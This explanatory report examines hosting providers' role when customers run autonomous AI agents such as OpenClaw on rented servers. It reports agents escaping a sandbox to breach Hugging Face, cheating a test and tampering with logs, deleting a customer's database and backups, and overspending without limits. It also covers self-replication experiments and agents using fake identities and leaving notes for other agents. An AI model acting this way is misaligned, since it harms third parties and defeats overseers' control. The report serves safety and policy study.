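# Hosting providers' responsibility when customers run autonomous AI agents on virtual private servers

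## What is a virtual private server, and how does an AI agent run on one?

A virtual private server (VPS) is a rented share of a physical machine that behaves like a separate computer. People have long used them for websites, mail and online games, and the cheapest cost a few dollars a month. Since early 2026, many people have rented them to run AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to choose and carry out a series of actions, such as running commands or sending messages, towards a goal. An agent runs continuously, often with wide control of the machine, and its owner may not check on it for days. If it attacks another computer, sends spam or keeps running after its owner wants it to stop, the company that rents out the server (the host) is one of the few parties able to shut it down. What people can reasonably ask of a host depends on how much of the arrangement it controls,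 which varies widely between hosts.

### How a host divides a machine

A physical server in a data centre may have dozens of processor cores and hundreds of gigabytes of memory. The host installs a hypervisor on it, a program that runs several operating systems on the same hardware. For each customer, the hypervisor sets up a virtual machine with some processor time, a block of memory, a file or storage volume that serves as its hard disk, and a virtual network card with an internet address. The operating system inside starts up as if it had a computer to itself, and in normal operation it cannot read other virtual machines' memory or disks. Most customers leave their share idle most of the time, so a host can promise more processor time in total than the machine has, which is a large part of why virtual private servers are so cheap.

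On Linux, the usual operating system for a VPS, the customer normally receives the root account. With it, the customer can install or delete any program, read every file, open network ports, create more accounts and switch off the logs. The host controls the virtual machine itself, and can pause it, copy its disk, disconnect its network card or delete it without a password from the customer. But the host can't readily see what the programs inside are for, since a busy processor looks much the same whether the customer runs an online shop or an agent.

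With an unmanaged VPS, the host maintains the hardware and network, and the customer does everything else, from security updates to backups. With a managed VPS, the host takes on some or all of that work. For example, Hosting.com offers a server with agent software already running, which the company patches, monitors and backs up (*OpenClaw VPS Hosting, Pre-Installed and Always On*). Some managed hosts also keep root access for themselves. *Hostinger Managed OpenClaw im Test* (Rentrop, 2026) lists the lack of root access as a drawback of Hostinger's managed service. A company that rents out only the machine is an infrastructure host, and one that also installs and maintains the agent is a managed agent host. These labels fit products better than companies, since Hostinger also sells an ordinary VPS with the same agent software as a one-click option.

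A reseller rents servers from one host and sells them, or a service built on them, under its own name. The host's customer is then the reseller, so the host may not know who is using a particular machine. Software companies have entered this market too. Laravel, which makes tools for web developers, lets customers order a server for an agent from the same screen where they manage their websites, without dealing separately with the hardware's owner.

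### From order to operation

DigitalOcean, an American host that sells virtual servers called Droplets, publishes a setup guide, *OpenClaw*, that shows the whole process. The OpenClaw software is the best-known agent software of this kind. It is separate from the model and connects it to tools, memory and messaging accounts.

The customer picks OpenClaw from a catalogue of ready-made images, which are copies of a disk with an operating system and programs already installed. In February 2026, DigitalOcean announced prices starting at $12 a month. VPSBenchmarks' *OpenClaw 1-click installer on Contabo VPS* (2026) gives €4.50 as the price of a suitable server at the German host Contabo. Once the server is running, the customer logs in as root through a remote command line. A setup script prompts for a model provider and an API key. The model provider is the company that runs the AI model and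 answers the agent's requests over the internet, and the API key is a secret string that the company uses to identify and bill the account. To connect Telegram, the customer registers a new bot, pastes its token into the server and adds their own Telegram user number to a list of permitted people. They can then message the agent like any other contact.

At this stage the agent can do little except talk, because the image's cautious defaults block shell commands and outgoing network calls. DigitalOcean describes the resulting confusion as the most common issue after a fresh install. To fix it, DigitalOcean has the customer enter three settings as root. One gives commands a process to run through, another unlocks commands and network access, and the third turns off the prompts that ask a person to approve a command. On a server with no screen, "nobody's there to approve anything" and the command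 would wait forever. The agent still runs under an ordinary account without root rights. But a customer who follows these instructions ends up with an agent that acts on the internet without human approval, so the host that published them can hardly be surprised when agents run unsupervised.

OpenClaw's *Agent loop* describes the process that follows. When a message arrives, OpenClaw combines it with standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far, and sends it all to the model. The model returns either an answer or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, OpenClaw checks that the request has the right form, carries it out, adds the result to the conversation and sends the longer text back to the model. Asked why a website is slow, for example, a model might request the server's logs, then a test download, then a change to a configuration file,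 before replying. OpenClaw saves the record to disk. By default, one attempt with one model can last up to 48 hours, and the operator (the person or organisation that sets the agent running) can remove that limit.

The loop can also start without a message from a person. Hall, Michels and Sekar, writing for the hosting company Akamai, say the apparent magic is "a loop, a queue, and a timer" in *Your OpenClaw Agent Doesn't Sleep. Your Laptop Does*. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* explains that, in current versions, the standard setup creates a job that prompts the model every 30 minutes to look for anything that needs attention. If the model finds nothing to report, the job ends silently. Hall and colleagues also show how to install the agent as a background service, which keeps running after the customer disconnects and starts again when the server reboots. OpenClaw's *Linux server* includes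 a restart policy that restarts the service five seconds after a crash.

The agent's memory is also stored on the rented machine. According to Vultr, another host, OpenClaw saves its configuration, credentials, session records, dated daily logs and a file of long-term facts there. The customer can back up these files and restore them on a new server. A host that suspends a VPS, by stopping it or disconnecting it from the network while keeping its data, halts that copy of the agent but cannot control a backup kept elsewhere.

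### Where the model runs

The model that chooses the agent's actions usually runs elsewhere, because a large model needs expensive graphics processors that a cheap VPS does not have. Hall and colleagues recommend the smallest server on Akamai's price list because "the VM itself is just running a process", while the heavy computation happens at the model provider.

The host and the model provider can therefore stop the same agent independently, the host by suspending the server and the model provider by disabling the API key. Without a working key, the agent can't use the model to choose its next step; DigitalOcean warns customers that an invalid or expired key makes the agent "silently do nothing". The model provider receives the text of the agent's requests, including proposed commands and their results. The host can see how much traffic leaves the server and where it goes, but encryption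 normally hides the content.

Neither method stops the agent completely. A script that the agent has already started can keep running after the key is disabled, because it does not need a model. The operator can also configure a fallback model from a different company, so that the agent continues if the first company refuses its requests. OpenRouter, one of the choices in DigitalOcean's setup script, passes requests on to many model providers. An operator who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, needs no outside model provider. Such a model could run on the VPS if it is small or the server is large, or on a second machine that the first host does not know about. Only the hosts and the operator could then switch the agent off.

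Some hosts control both the server and the agent's access to a model. Amazon added OpenClaw to Lightsail, its simple VPS service, on 4 March 2026 and made Amazon Bedrock, its own service for running models, the default (AWS, *Amazon Lightsail now offers OpenClaw, a private self-hosted AI assistant*, 2026). DigitalOcean and Vultr offer their own model services as an option. Hostinger's *OpenClaw VPS Hosting* bundles AI credits with the server, so the buyer needs no separate account with a model provider. A host in this position bills for the agent's use of the model as well as for the machine, which makes it harder to argue that it merely rents out hardware.

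### The chain of parties

Between the building where the machine stands and the person who gives the agent its instructions there can be eight separate parties.

| Party | What it controls | What it can do about a running agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Building, power, cooling, cabling | Cut off a machine or a whole rack, which usually hits other customers too |
| Owner of the internet addresses | Registration of the server's address, often including the contact for abuse complaints | Withdraw the address, which takes the server offline but leaves the agent running |
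| Host | Physical machine and hypervisor; under managed hosting also the operating system and agent software | Suspend, copy or delete the server |
| Reseller | The customer's account and billing, sometimes the agent's setup | Suspend the server through its own account with the host |
| Customer | The rental contract and, on an unmanaged VPS, root | Stop the agent or delete the server |
| Operator | The agent's instructions, keys and connected accounts | Change the instructions, revoke the keys, stop the agent |
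| Developer of the agent software | Code, default settings, updates | Publish a fix, which works only where someone installs it |
| Model provider | The model and the account behind the key | Refuse the agent's requests |

One company often fills several rows. Amazon can be the data centre operator, address owner, host and model provider, while a small reseller may own none of the equipment and rent its addresses too. An abuse complaint (a report that a server is attacking, spamming or otherwise harming someone) commonly goes to the contact listed in the address registry. If the chain is long, two or three companies may have to forward the complaint before it reaches anyone who knows the customer.

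The customer and the operator are usually the same person, but DigitalOcean's size recommendations include teams of more than 50 people sharing one server. The host then has one name on the contract, while dozens of people may be giving the agent work. OpenClaw's developers accept a shared agent only if all its users trust one another, which a host has no practical way to check.

The software's developer has limited power over agents that customers run. OpenClaw carries the MIT licence, which lets anyone run and alter the program without asking, so the project cannot recall a copy. Updates depend on whoever runs the server; on a DigitalOcean Droplet, the customer has to start the update script as root. Messaging companies also have limited power. Telegram could delete the agent's bot, but that would close only one channel and leave the scheduled jobs running.

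### OpenClaw and the market for agent hosting

OpenClaw is less than a year old. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published its first code on 24 November 2025 as Warelay, a tool for sending and answering WhatsApp messages. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) traced its later names through the project's version history. It became CLAWDIS on 3 December and in early January 2026 Clawdbot, the name under which many people first heard of it. According to OpenClaw, Anthropic, whose model is called Claude, then asked for a change on trademark grounds. The project became Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw on 30 January. In mid-February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and would hand the project to an independent foundation (Willison, 2026).

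Hosting companies quickly added support for OpenClaw. On 29 January, while enthusiasts were buying Mac mini computers to keep their agents running at home, Cloudflare's *Introducing Moltworker* (2026) described a way to run the software on Cloudflare's own platform, which is not a VPS service. Contabo had a one-click installer by 7 February. OVHcloud had published a guide, *How to install an OpenClaw agent on a VPS*, by 9 February, and DigitalOcean was advertising a ready-made image by 10 February. By mid-March, the largest Chinese cloud companies, including Alibaba Cloud, Tencent Cloud and Baidu, had all adopted OpenClaw or a variant of it, Fortune (2026) reported. Tencent Cloud later sponsored the project, and The Next Web (2026) described its contribution as servers for one-click deployment.

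The number of agents running on rented servers is much harder to establish than the number of companies selling the service. China Innovation Watch, a newsletter that draws partly on other outlets, reported that Tencent Cloud had more than 100,000 OpenClaw users on its VPS product alone. The figure is second-hand and does not show how many of those users kept their agents running. Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) reported in April that many Chinese users had lost enthusiasm in less than a month because setting up an agent took too much time, skill and money.

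Managed products address that complaint. Klaus, for example, is a hosted version of OpenClaw. Its buyers never create an API key or type a command, and the agent comes with its own email address, according to Y Combinator's *Klaus*. People who buy an agent this way are unlikely to spot a bad configuration or know how to shut the agent down if the chat window stops responding. The company that set it up may be the only party with both the access and the knowledge to intervene.

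## What has happened when AI agents ran on rented servers?

The best-documented incidents are more complicated than a customer running one agent on one cheap VPS. In one, the agent ordered the servers itself. In another, agents running on their developer's own computers took over a container that a stranger had rented. The incidents also differed in what the host could have known and in its relationship with the person or company behind the agent.

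### DN42: an agent that ordered its own servers

DN42 is a hobbyist network whose members practise running the routing and naming systems of the real internet. On 9 May 2026 an AI agent opened a request on the network's code-hosting site, introducing itself as "a friendly AI agent". It asked an administrator to register it because its instructions did not allow it to write code in repositories. Its operator, who went by JertLinc, wanted an index of the network and had given the agent a key to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The key was due to expire the following week. The network engineer Lan Tian published the story four days later in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026).

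DN42's members told the agent to read the registration guide and closed the request. In their chat channel, some suspected that an "index" meant a port scan, in which a program tries many addresses to see which services respond. Such scans are fairly common on DN42, and many members don't mind them. But according to the post, people who run one usually announce it on the mailing list first, let others opt out and keep the request rate reasonable.

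The operator had authorised the scan of DN42, set a deadline and given the agent full access to the AWS account with no spending limit, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026). The agent chose to set up five servers, each with 48 virtual processors and a 22.5-gigabit-per-second network connection, along with load balancers and other services, to scan "at 20 Gbps with redundancy and fail-over capacity". It then applied its setup template repeatedly, which duplicated the whole arrangement. Community members estimated that a $5-a-month VPS could have done the job. Most DN42 nodes are themselves small virtual private servers, so a scan at the planned speed could have overloaded the machines it was meant to list.

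DN42 members noticed the agent within minutes because it had written to them. The operator shut it down after about 24 hours and, according to InfoQ, discovered the cost only when Amazon charged the card $6,531.30. DN42 members may have caused some of that cost, because Lan Tian describes them feeding the agent false information and trying to make it waste paid traffic.

Amazon had the relevant information much earlier than the operator did. Its activity log records a server launch within minutes, while its billing data, on which customers' budget alerts depend, can lag by up to 24 hours. But the log showed orders made with a valid key, and large customers order servers of this size every day. Nothing in InfoQ's account suggests that Amazon intervened while the agent was running. InfoQ reports that Amazon later agreed to reduce the bill by 71%, to $1,894. The article cites no statement from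 Amazon on this, so the lower figure probably comes from the operator.

The documented harm was therefore financial and fell on the operator, who concluded that "next time a better agent is needed". DN42 banned the agent and adopted a rule that only real people may take part.

### Stolen keys on a rented server

Alongside the DN42 bill, InfoQ reports a larger one of $14,000, which Amazon charged a three-person agency for a single day. The agency normally paid $10 to $15 a month. Attackers had copied access keys from one of the agency's rented virtual servers and used them to run Claude models through Bedrock, Amazon's model service. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant, described the case on LinkedIn.

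The agency had been experimenting with a chatbot and expected to spend less than $100 on a small, cheap model. But the keys on the server gave full access to Bedrock. In 2025, Amazon had also removed the switch for enabling individual models, so every model was available by default. The agency had authorised none of this use, and again the card charge was the first sign of it.

Igor Zhdanko, a solutions architect whom InfoQ quotes, points out that thieves once had to do more work to profit from a stolen cloud key. To mine cryptocurrency, for instance, they had to start servers, avoid detection and wait for the money to accumulate. A thief with a key to a model service can make money immediately by reselling access to the model, without starting any servers. Someone watching the account only for strange new servers would have missed this theft.

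The weakness in the chatbot experiment also applies to autonomous agents, since an OpenClaw server keeps its keys on the rented disk too. If the owner leaves the control page open to the internet or installs a malicious add-on, an intruder can gain both the stored keys and a working agent with permission to use them. The host of an unmanaged VPS would still see a paying customer's server making encrypted connections to a model provider, as before the intrusion. A managed agent host is in a different position because it chose the configuration and often the bundled add-ons.

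### Hugging Face and Modal: a stranger's container as a foothold

The most serious case began as a test in July 2026, when OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* names two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents had permission to attack the targets they were given inside a sandbox (an isolated environment) and to fetch software packages through an internal service, but not to use the open internet.

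OpenAI had several warnings. In May, agents in training runs began leaving one another notes on the package service, and by 26 May some had used a flaw in that service to reach the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents probing the research network, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. On 5 July responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of the package service. They took it offline, repaired it and resumed the cyber evaluations on 7 July. A day later, agents were on the internet again through a different flaw.

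They then looked for material about their test on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They got there through Modal, a New York company that rents out computing for AI work. Modal is not strictly a VPS host, because its customers run their code in containers, which are isolated environments that share a machine's operating system or a layer beneath it. But any VPS host could face the same problem. One Modal customer had published an application that would run code from anyone on the internet without requiring a password, and an agent used it to gain full control of the customer's container.

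From there the agents relayed traffic, stored tools and directed the attack. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained administrator access to one of its server clusters and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the summary of Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions. According to that summary, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the test. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or published software.

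According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, dated 16 July 2026, the company could tell that an autonomous agent system was responsible for an intrusion, but not whose it was or which model it used. The company's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, had detected the intrusion, and staff had closed the entry points, rebuilt machines and replaced credentials.

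OpenAI read the notice and contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, an unrelated alert led OpenAI staff to the ExploitGym agents. The companies connected the agents to the attack on 20 July, when credentials that OpenAI had found among the agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced. By then Hugging Face had reported the attack to the FBI, according to Nolan's (2026) Fortune article, *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer*. So for a week after the attack ended, nobody who received a complaint could have passed it to the agents' operator, because OpenAI did not know that the agents were its own.

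#### What Modal could have seen

Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* says that the intruder never left the customer's own container and that no other customer's work was affected. The company adds that this kind of open access is never the default, and that it gives customers tools to require a password and restrict outgoing connections. Early coverage was harsher on Modal, but Hugging Face later amended its post to clarify that Modal's infrastructure had not been compromised, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's report is consistent with Modal's account on this point, and the three companies' accounts leave little reason to doubt it.

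Isolation protected Modal's other customers but not Hugging Face. From the container, the agents sent requests to outside services with stolen credentials, opened short-lived tunnels and posted results on public websites. They also enrolled the container in Hugging Face's private network and used it to download a private 731-megabyte file. Like any host, Modal could have seen where this traffic went. It is less clear whether Modal should have found it suspicious, because the customer's application was built to run strangers' code and unfamiliar activity was normal for it.

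Modal's statement doesn't mention any alert from Modal during those days or any suspension of the customer. The logs that explain the attack came from other sources, and Hugging Face says it retrieved some of them from the container while it was fighting off the intrusion. Much of the best evidence was therefore on a rented machine, and the victim got to it first. If the agents or the customer had deleted the container earlier, the reconstruction would have been much less complete.

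The public record does not show who the customer was, though Modal knows which account it billed. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the application was tied to CyberGym, the project behind the ExploitGym test, and Modal declined to comment. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes a 30 July correction in which Hugging Face attributes the application to an unknown third party who had only labelled it CyberGym. The application also had an open entry point that the original CyberGym software lacks. OpenAI's report still calls it a CyberGym application.

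#### Other accounts, and the question of motive

Modal's customer was one of several strangers whose accounts the agents accessed. Nolan reported that OpenAI counted four accounts on four services. The agents used one as a relay and another for storage, and only looked at the other two. From 9 to 13 July, they kept credentials and attack files in the storage account, which belonged to a user of a company that OpenAI calls "Organization 1".

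An earlier episode comes closer to ordinary hosting. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated OpenAI workload found six Hugging Face access tokens that their owners had exposed publicly. One agent used a token to set up a small proxy (a program that passes on web traffic) on Hugging Face's service for hosting customers' applications. Hugging Face was the host this time, and its records would have shown a genuine user starting a small program. OpenAI says it has no evidence linking this to the July attack.

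Hugging Face believed that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, but an outside review suggests a more complicated motive. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to Greenblatt's summary, the agents found a general way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the cheat, and some tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. In both accounts, the agents were using forbidden means to pursue the task OpenAI had set.

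Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, running on their own machines. Any host investigating a hijacked server would face the same obstacle, and a small hosting company with no such model ready would have to read the logs by hand or wait for outside help.

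### PocketOS and Railway: a deletion through the host's own interface

In spring 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a customer of the cloud host Railway. The agent did this with a single request to Railway's programming interface, which customers' software uses to manage their servers and data.

Railway's own software did the damage by carrying out an instruction that the agent sent in an accepted form, without breaking into anything. The instruction would have looked the same if a person had sent it. Railway therefore contributed to the incident more through its design than through a failure of detection. It decided how much one request could destroy, whether that request could reach the backups, and whether deletion took effect at once or after a delay. Similarly, in the DN42 case, Amazon let one key order any number of large servers. Both agents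 used the host's service as the host had built it, and monitoring the customer's traffic for attacks would have found nothing.

### Four kinds of case

These incidents differ in where the harmful decision came from. The DN42 incident was mainly the operator's mistake. The operator, JertLinc, asked for a scan and supplied a key with no spending limit, so the agent broke no stated rule when it ordered far too much equipment. If JertLinc had written "spend no more than $50", the agent would have exceeded its authority by making the same purchases. That instruction would have been in the agent's files or its conversation with the model, where Amazon would not normally look.

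In a hijacking, an outsider takes control of an agent or of the keys it uses. The $14,000 theft is the closest example here, although the thieves took only the keys and did not take control of the chatbot. An open OpenClaw control page or a malicious add-on would let an outsider control the agent itself. Modal's customer was also hijacked, in that case by an AI agent.

An agent exceeds its authority when it does something its operator has not allowed, without an outsider directing it. The attack on Hugging Face is the clearest example, since OpenAI had permitted attacks only on targets inside the test. The PocketOS deletion is another example if nobody had asked for it, but it was also partly an operator's mistake, because an agent should not hold a credential that can erase both the data and the backups.

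None of these cases involved deliberate misuse, in which the operator uses an agent to cause harm on purpose. On 16 July, however, the Hugging Face intrusion looked like deliberate misuse. Hugging Face described an attacker bound by no usage policy, and suspected the use of either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. It became clear that the intrusion was not deliberate misuse only after OpenAI's disclosure.

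A host that receives an abuse complaint is in much the same position as Hugging Face was that week. The complaint describes an attack that any of the four kinds of case could have produced. Stopping the server is a sensible first step in each, but the next step depends on the kind of case. A careless operator may only need to change a setting, while the victim of a hijacking needs new keys and a clean machine. A deliberate attacker would use a restored server to attack again.

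### How common are such incidents?

These few cases show that such incidents are possible, but not how often they happen, because the total number of agents is unknown and incidents become public for reasons that have little to do with their frequency. The DN42 incident became known because the agent wrote to a group of network enthusiasts, one of whom blogged about it. The $14,000 bill became known because a consultant wrote about it. Hugging Face had the staff and software to reconstruct thousands of actions, and OpenAI chose to identify itself. If an agent quietly sent spam from a €4.50 server, the host would probably record it as an ordinary hacked machine or not record it at all.

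There are some signs of a larger number of minor incidents. DN42 members described a "recent surge" of registrations by language models. Lan Tian mentions another agent that had registered correctly about two months earlier but never managed to connect. InfoQ describes surprise bills as a recurring pattern in forums about cloud costs. All of this is anecdotal, and the agents that failed to connect harmed nobody.

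The Hugging Face case is a particularly poor guide to the typical rented server. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, running without the usual safeguards on a test that rewards breaking into software. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on sale, also took part, but OpenAI had removed protections that are in place for customers. According to Axios, the UK government's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat at least some of the time. This suggests that the behaviour of OpenAI's agents was not a one-off. However, the institute's finding comes from tests, and an agent that sorts email on a small VPS has fewer reasons to break into anything.

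The number of incidents depends on how they are counted. The July attack could be counted as one incident, four misused accounts, about 1,200 agents sharing a message board or some 17,600 actions. Hosts can best calculate a useful incident rate because they receive the abuse complaints and know how many servers they rent out. They would have to record whether an agent was involved, but on an unmanaged VPS they often can't tell without the customer's help.

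## Could an AI agent keep running on rented servers after people lose control of it?

In the incidents so far, people could stop the agents once they knew which ones to stop. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside anyone's authority and those responsible cannot readily stop it. The attack on Hugging Face met only the first condition. Sourbut (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, noting that AI agents have already broken out of containment and into other people's systems but that a full escape remains hypothetical.

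### What an agent would need

To keep running, an agent needs a server, an account to rent it with, money for the bill, access to a model, and a way to continue after someone shuts it down.

An agent might have most of these without doing anything to get them. If its operator dies, or loses interest and forgets the password, the host keeps charging the card and the agent keeps working through its scheduled jobs until the card expires, the credit with the model provider runs out or somebody complains. Nobody is supervising the agent, but the host can still suspend the server as soon as it learns of the problem.

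An agent that had to find its own server would have to get through a host's sign-up process. The host decides which payments it accepts, whether it asks for proof of identity (which also burdens ordinary customers) and how many servers a new customer may order. But an agent that already holds a customer's credentials can skip sign-up. The DN42 agent ordered its servers with its operator's key, so Amazon had no new customer to check. OpenAI's agents took over a container at Modal that somebody else was paying for, and ordered nothing themselves. In these cases, limits on what one account can order or what one container can reach would have helped more than checking the customer's identity.

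A host has less influence over the agent's money and its model. Banks and payment companies decide who may hold an account with them, and the model provider decides whose requests it answers. To survive a shutdown, the agent would need a second copy already running elsewhere or a person willing to restore a backup, because stored files do nothing by themselves. A host can suspend every server on an account at once, so the second copy would have to be on a different account, and preferably with a different company, because each host can stop only the copies on its own machines.

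### Rented models and downloaded models

An agent that uses a model provider is easy to copy because its software, files and API key all fit on the cheapest VPS. But if the copies share a key, the provider can cut them all off, wherever the servers are, once it identifies and disables that key. An agent with stolen keys, or with accounts at several providers, would last longer, though the owner of each key may notice the charges.

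An agent that runs an open-weight model itself avoids that risk, but it needs a machine with enough memory to hold the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. People often compress a model to 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, which lowers its quality somewhat. At that size, a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 GB and one with 1 trillion needs about 500 GB, plus some memory for the conversation and the operating system.

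The table below names models from two studies of self-replication, in which an AI agent sets up a working copy of itself on another machine. The studies are *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), from the safety group Palisade Research, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory.

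| Parameters | Memory at 4 bits each | Roughly what could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 GB | Cheap VPS with 8 GB of memory |
| 27 billion (Qwen3.6-27B) | 13.5 GB | Larger VPS, or one consumer graphics card |
| 122 billion (Qwen3.5-122B-A10B) | 61 GB | One data-centre graphics processor with 80 GB |
| 358 billion (GLM-4.7) | 179 GB | Three such processors |
| 1 trillion (Kimi K2) | 500 GB | Seven such processors, in practice a server with eight |

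A model that fits in a VPS's memory may still run slowly, because a standard model reads all its parameters from memory to produce each token (a word or part of one). If the VPS can read 20 GB a second, an 8-billion-parameter model produces at most five tokens a second, so a 500-token reply takes more than a minute and a half. An agent could work at that speed, but models of this size make more errors than large ones, and nobody corrects an unsupervised agent's mistakes.

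The two kinds of agent therefore threaten different kinds of host. An agent that rents its model can run on any cheap VPS, so it is likely to turn up at ordinary VPS hosts, where the model provider can also help stop it. A capable agent that runs its own model needs graphics processors (GPUs), which ordinary VPS hosts mostly don't rent out. That agent threatens companies that rent out GPUs, and they have no model provider to help them.

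### Tests of self-replication

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) first tested the skills separately. Black and colleagues published its benchmark, RepliBench, in April 2025. It has 20 groups of tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, copying out a model's weights (the files that hold its parameters), installing them on new machines, and staying there. According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups when it had ten attempts at each task and needed only one success.

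Some RepliBench tasks cover what a host or a bank asks of a new customer, such as passing identity checks for financial services or buying computing power from a cloud provider. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI gave later results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The strongest models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on a machine and keep access to it. AISI gives these scores by stage, so they don't show how often a model passed an identity check.

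AISI still considered real-world success unlikely, because the tasks are simplified and a real agent would have to complete several in a row without anyone noticing. If five independent steps each succeed 60% of the time, all five succeed only about 8% of the time. An agent can try again after a failure, but a rejected payment or a failed sign-up leaves a record at the host.

Air and colleagues tested these steps together in experiments published in May 2026. In the main experiment, an agent started on one machine and had to break into a second that the researchers had left vulnerable. It then had to copy a model and its agent software across and get the copy to answer requests. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, succeeded in 9 of 47 runs (19%). The smaller Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 (33%), on a single GPU. These rates exclude runs in which the model refused the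 task, and the larger Qwen model refused in 77 of 124 runs.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best result, succeeding in 29 of 36 runs (81%), compared with 2 of 36 for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier. Claude's weights are on Anthropic's computers, out of the agent's reach, so the researchers had it install the Qwen model instead of copying itself. The 81% therefore measures how well a strong model can set up a weaker one on somebody else's machine. This still matters to a host because the copy needs no model provider, unlike the agent that installed it.

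Air and colleagues also tested whether an AI agent could copy itself across ordinary rented machines, using four GPU servers from three companies in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They started Qwen3.6-27B on the first server with one prompt. The agent broke into the second server and copied itself there, that copy did the same to the third, and the next copy reached the fourth. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human intervention, so the method can work outside a laboratory. But the researchers had rented all four servers, planted the weaknesses and arranged for each agent to find the next target. No other customers were harmed and the companies had no abuse complaints to answer, so the experiment could not test how a host would respond.

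Finding targets would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory, according to the paper. Few servers on the internet have suitable GPUs, and fewer still are open to attack by a model of this quality. The test machines also lacked the usual defences, such as web application firewalls and intrusion detection. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist, compared such test environments to "soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He added that sending 100 GB through a company's network after every break-in would be very conspicuous. That is a good objection for an office network, but a weaker one for a company that rents out GPUs, since its customers move models of that size all the time.

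In February 2026, Liu and colleagues introduced a test of whether a model sets up a complete, working replica of itself when it has limited resources and faces repeated threats of termination. Some of this pressure exists in commercial hosting, where hosts commonly email customers before suspending a server over an unpaid bill. An agent that manages its operator's inbox would receive that warning.

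The newest experiments suggest that an agent might not need a hosting provider. Banyan Hill's *The AI That Refuses to Die*, an investment newsletter, describes an Anthropic study in which researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes at about $55 each and split a 26-billion-parameter model among them. The model produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a 500-token reply would take about 21 minutes. In a separate test on eight simulated devices that were easy to access, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 spread to all eight in four of five trials and to seven in the other. In that test too, a large model carried out the spread and installed a smaller one. Anthropic's researchers reportedly expect smaller models to be able to spread by themselves by the end of 2026.

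Splitting a model this way also makes the memory limits in the table less restrictive, because several small servers could together hold a model too large for one of them. But at the speed of the TV boxes, an agent that needs 50 replies to finish a job would take more than 17 hours. Cheap virtual servers would probably be faster, since they have better processors and connections than TV boxes, but the newsletter does not describe a test on them.

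### Would an agent try?

In all these tests, somebody told the model to replicate or put it under pressure to do so. Air and colleagues distinguish the ability to replicate from the tendency to do it, and measured only the ability. The evidence on tendency is mixed. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they had access to a group of servers and were under operational pressure. They also cite Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. But by December 2025, AISI had seen no spontaneous attempt at self-replication in its own evaluations.

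The closest thing to a test on the open internet happened by accident. In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, giving them internet access and turning off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them across its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

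In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left public instructions on the code-hosting site GitHub for other agents on how to reuse its accounts and files, and later agents did so.

None of these agents copied itself to a new server or tried to break out of its sandbox. AISI found no resulting harm and believes the agents were trying to solve the challenge. In some runs, a faulty prompt had made the challenge look impossible to solve by legitimate means. But the agents also created accounts under false names on a commercial service, and they left instructions and tools that outlasted the run that made them. Both would help an agent persist. If a host deleted such an agent's server, the accounts,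 instructions and tools would still be available to the next agent.

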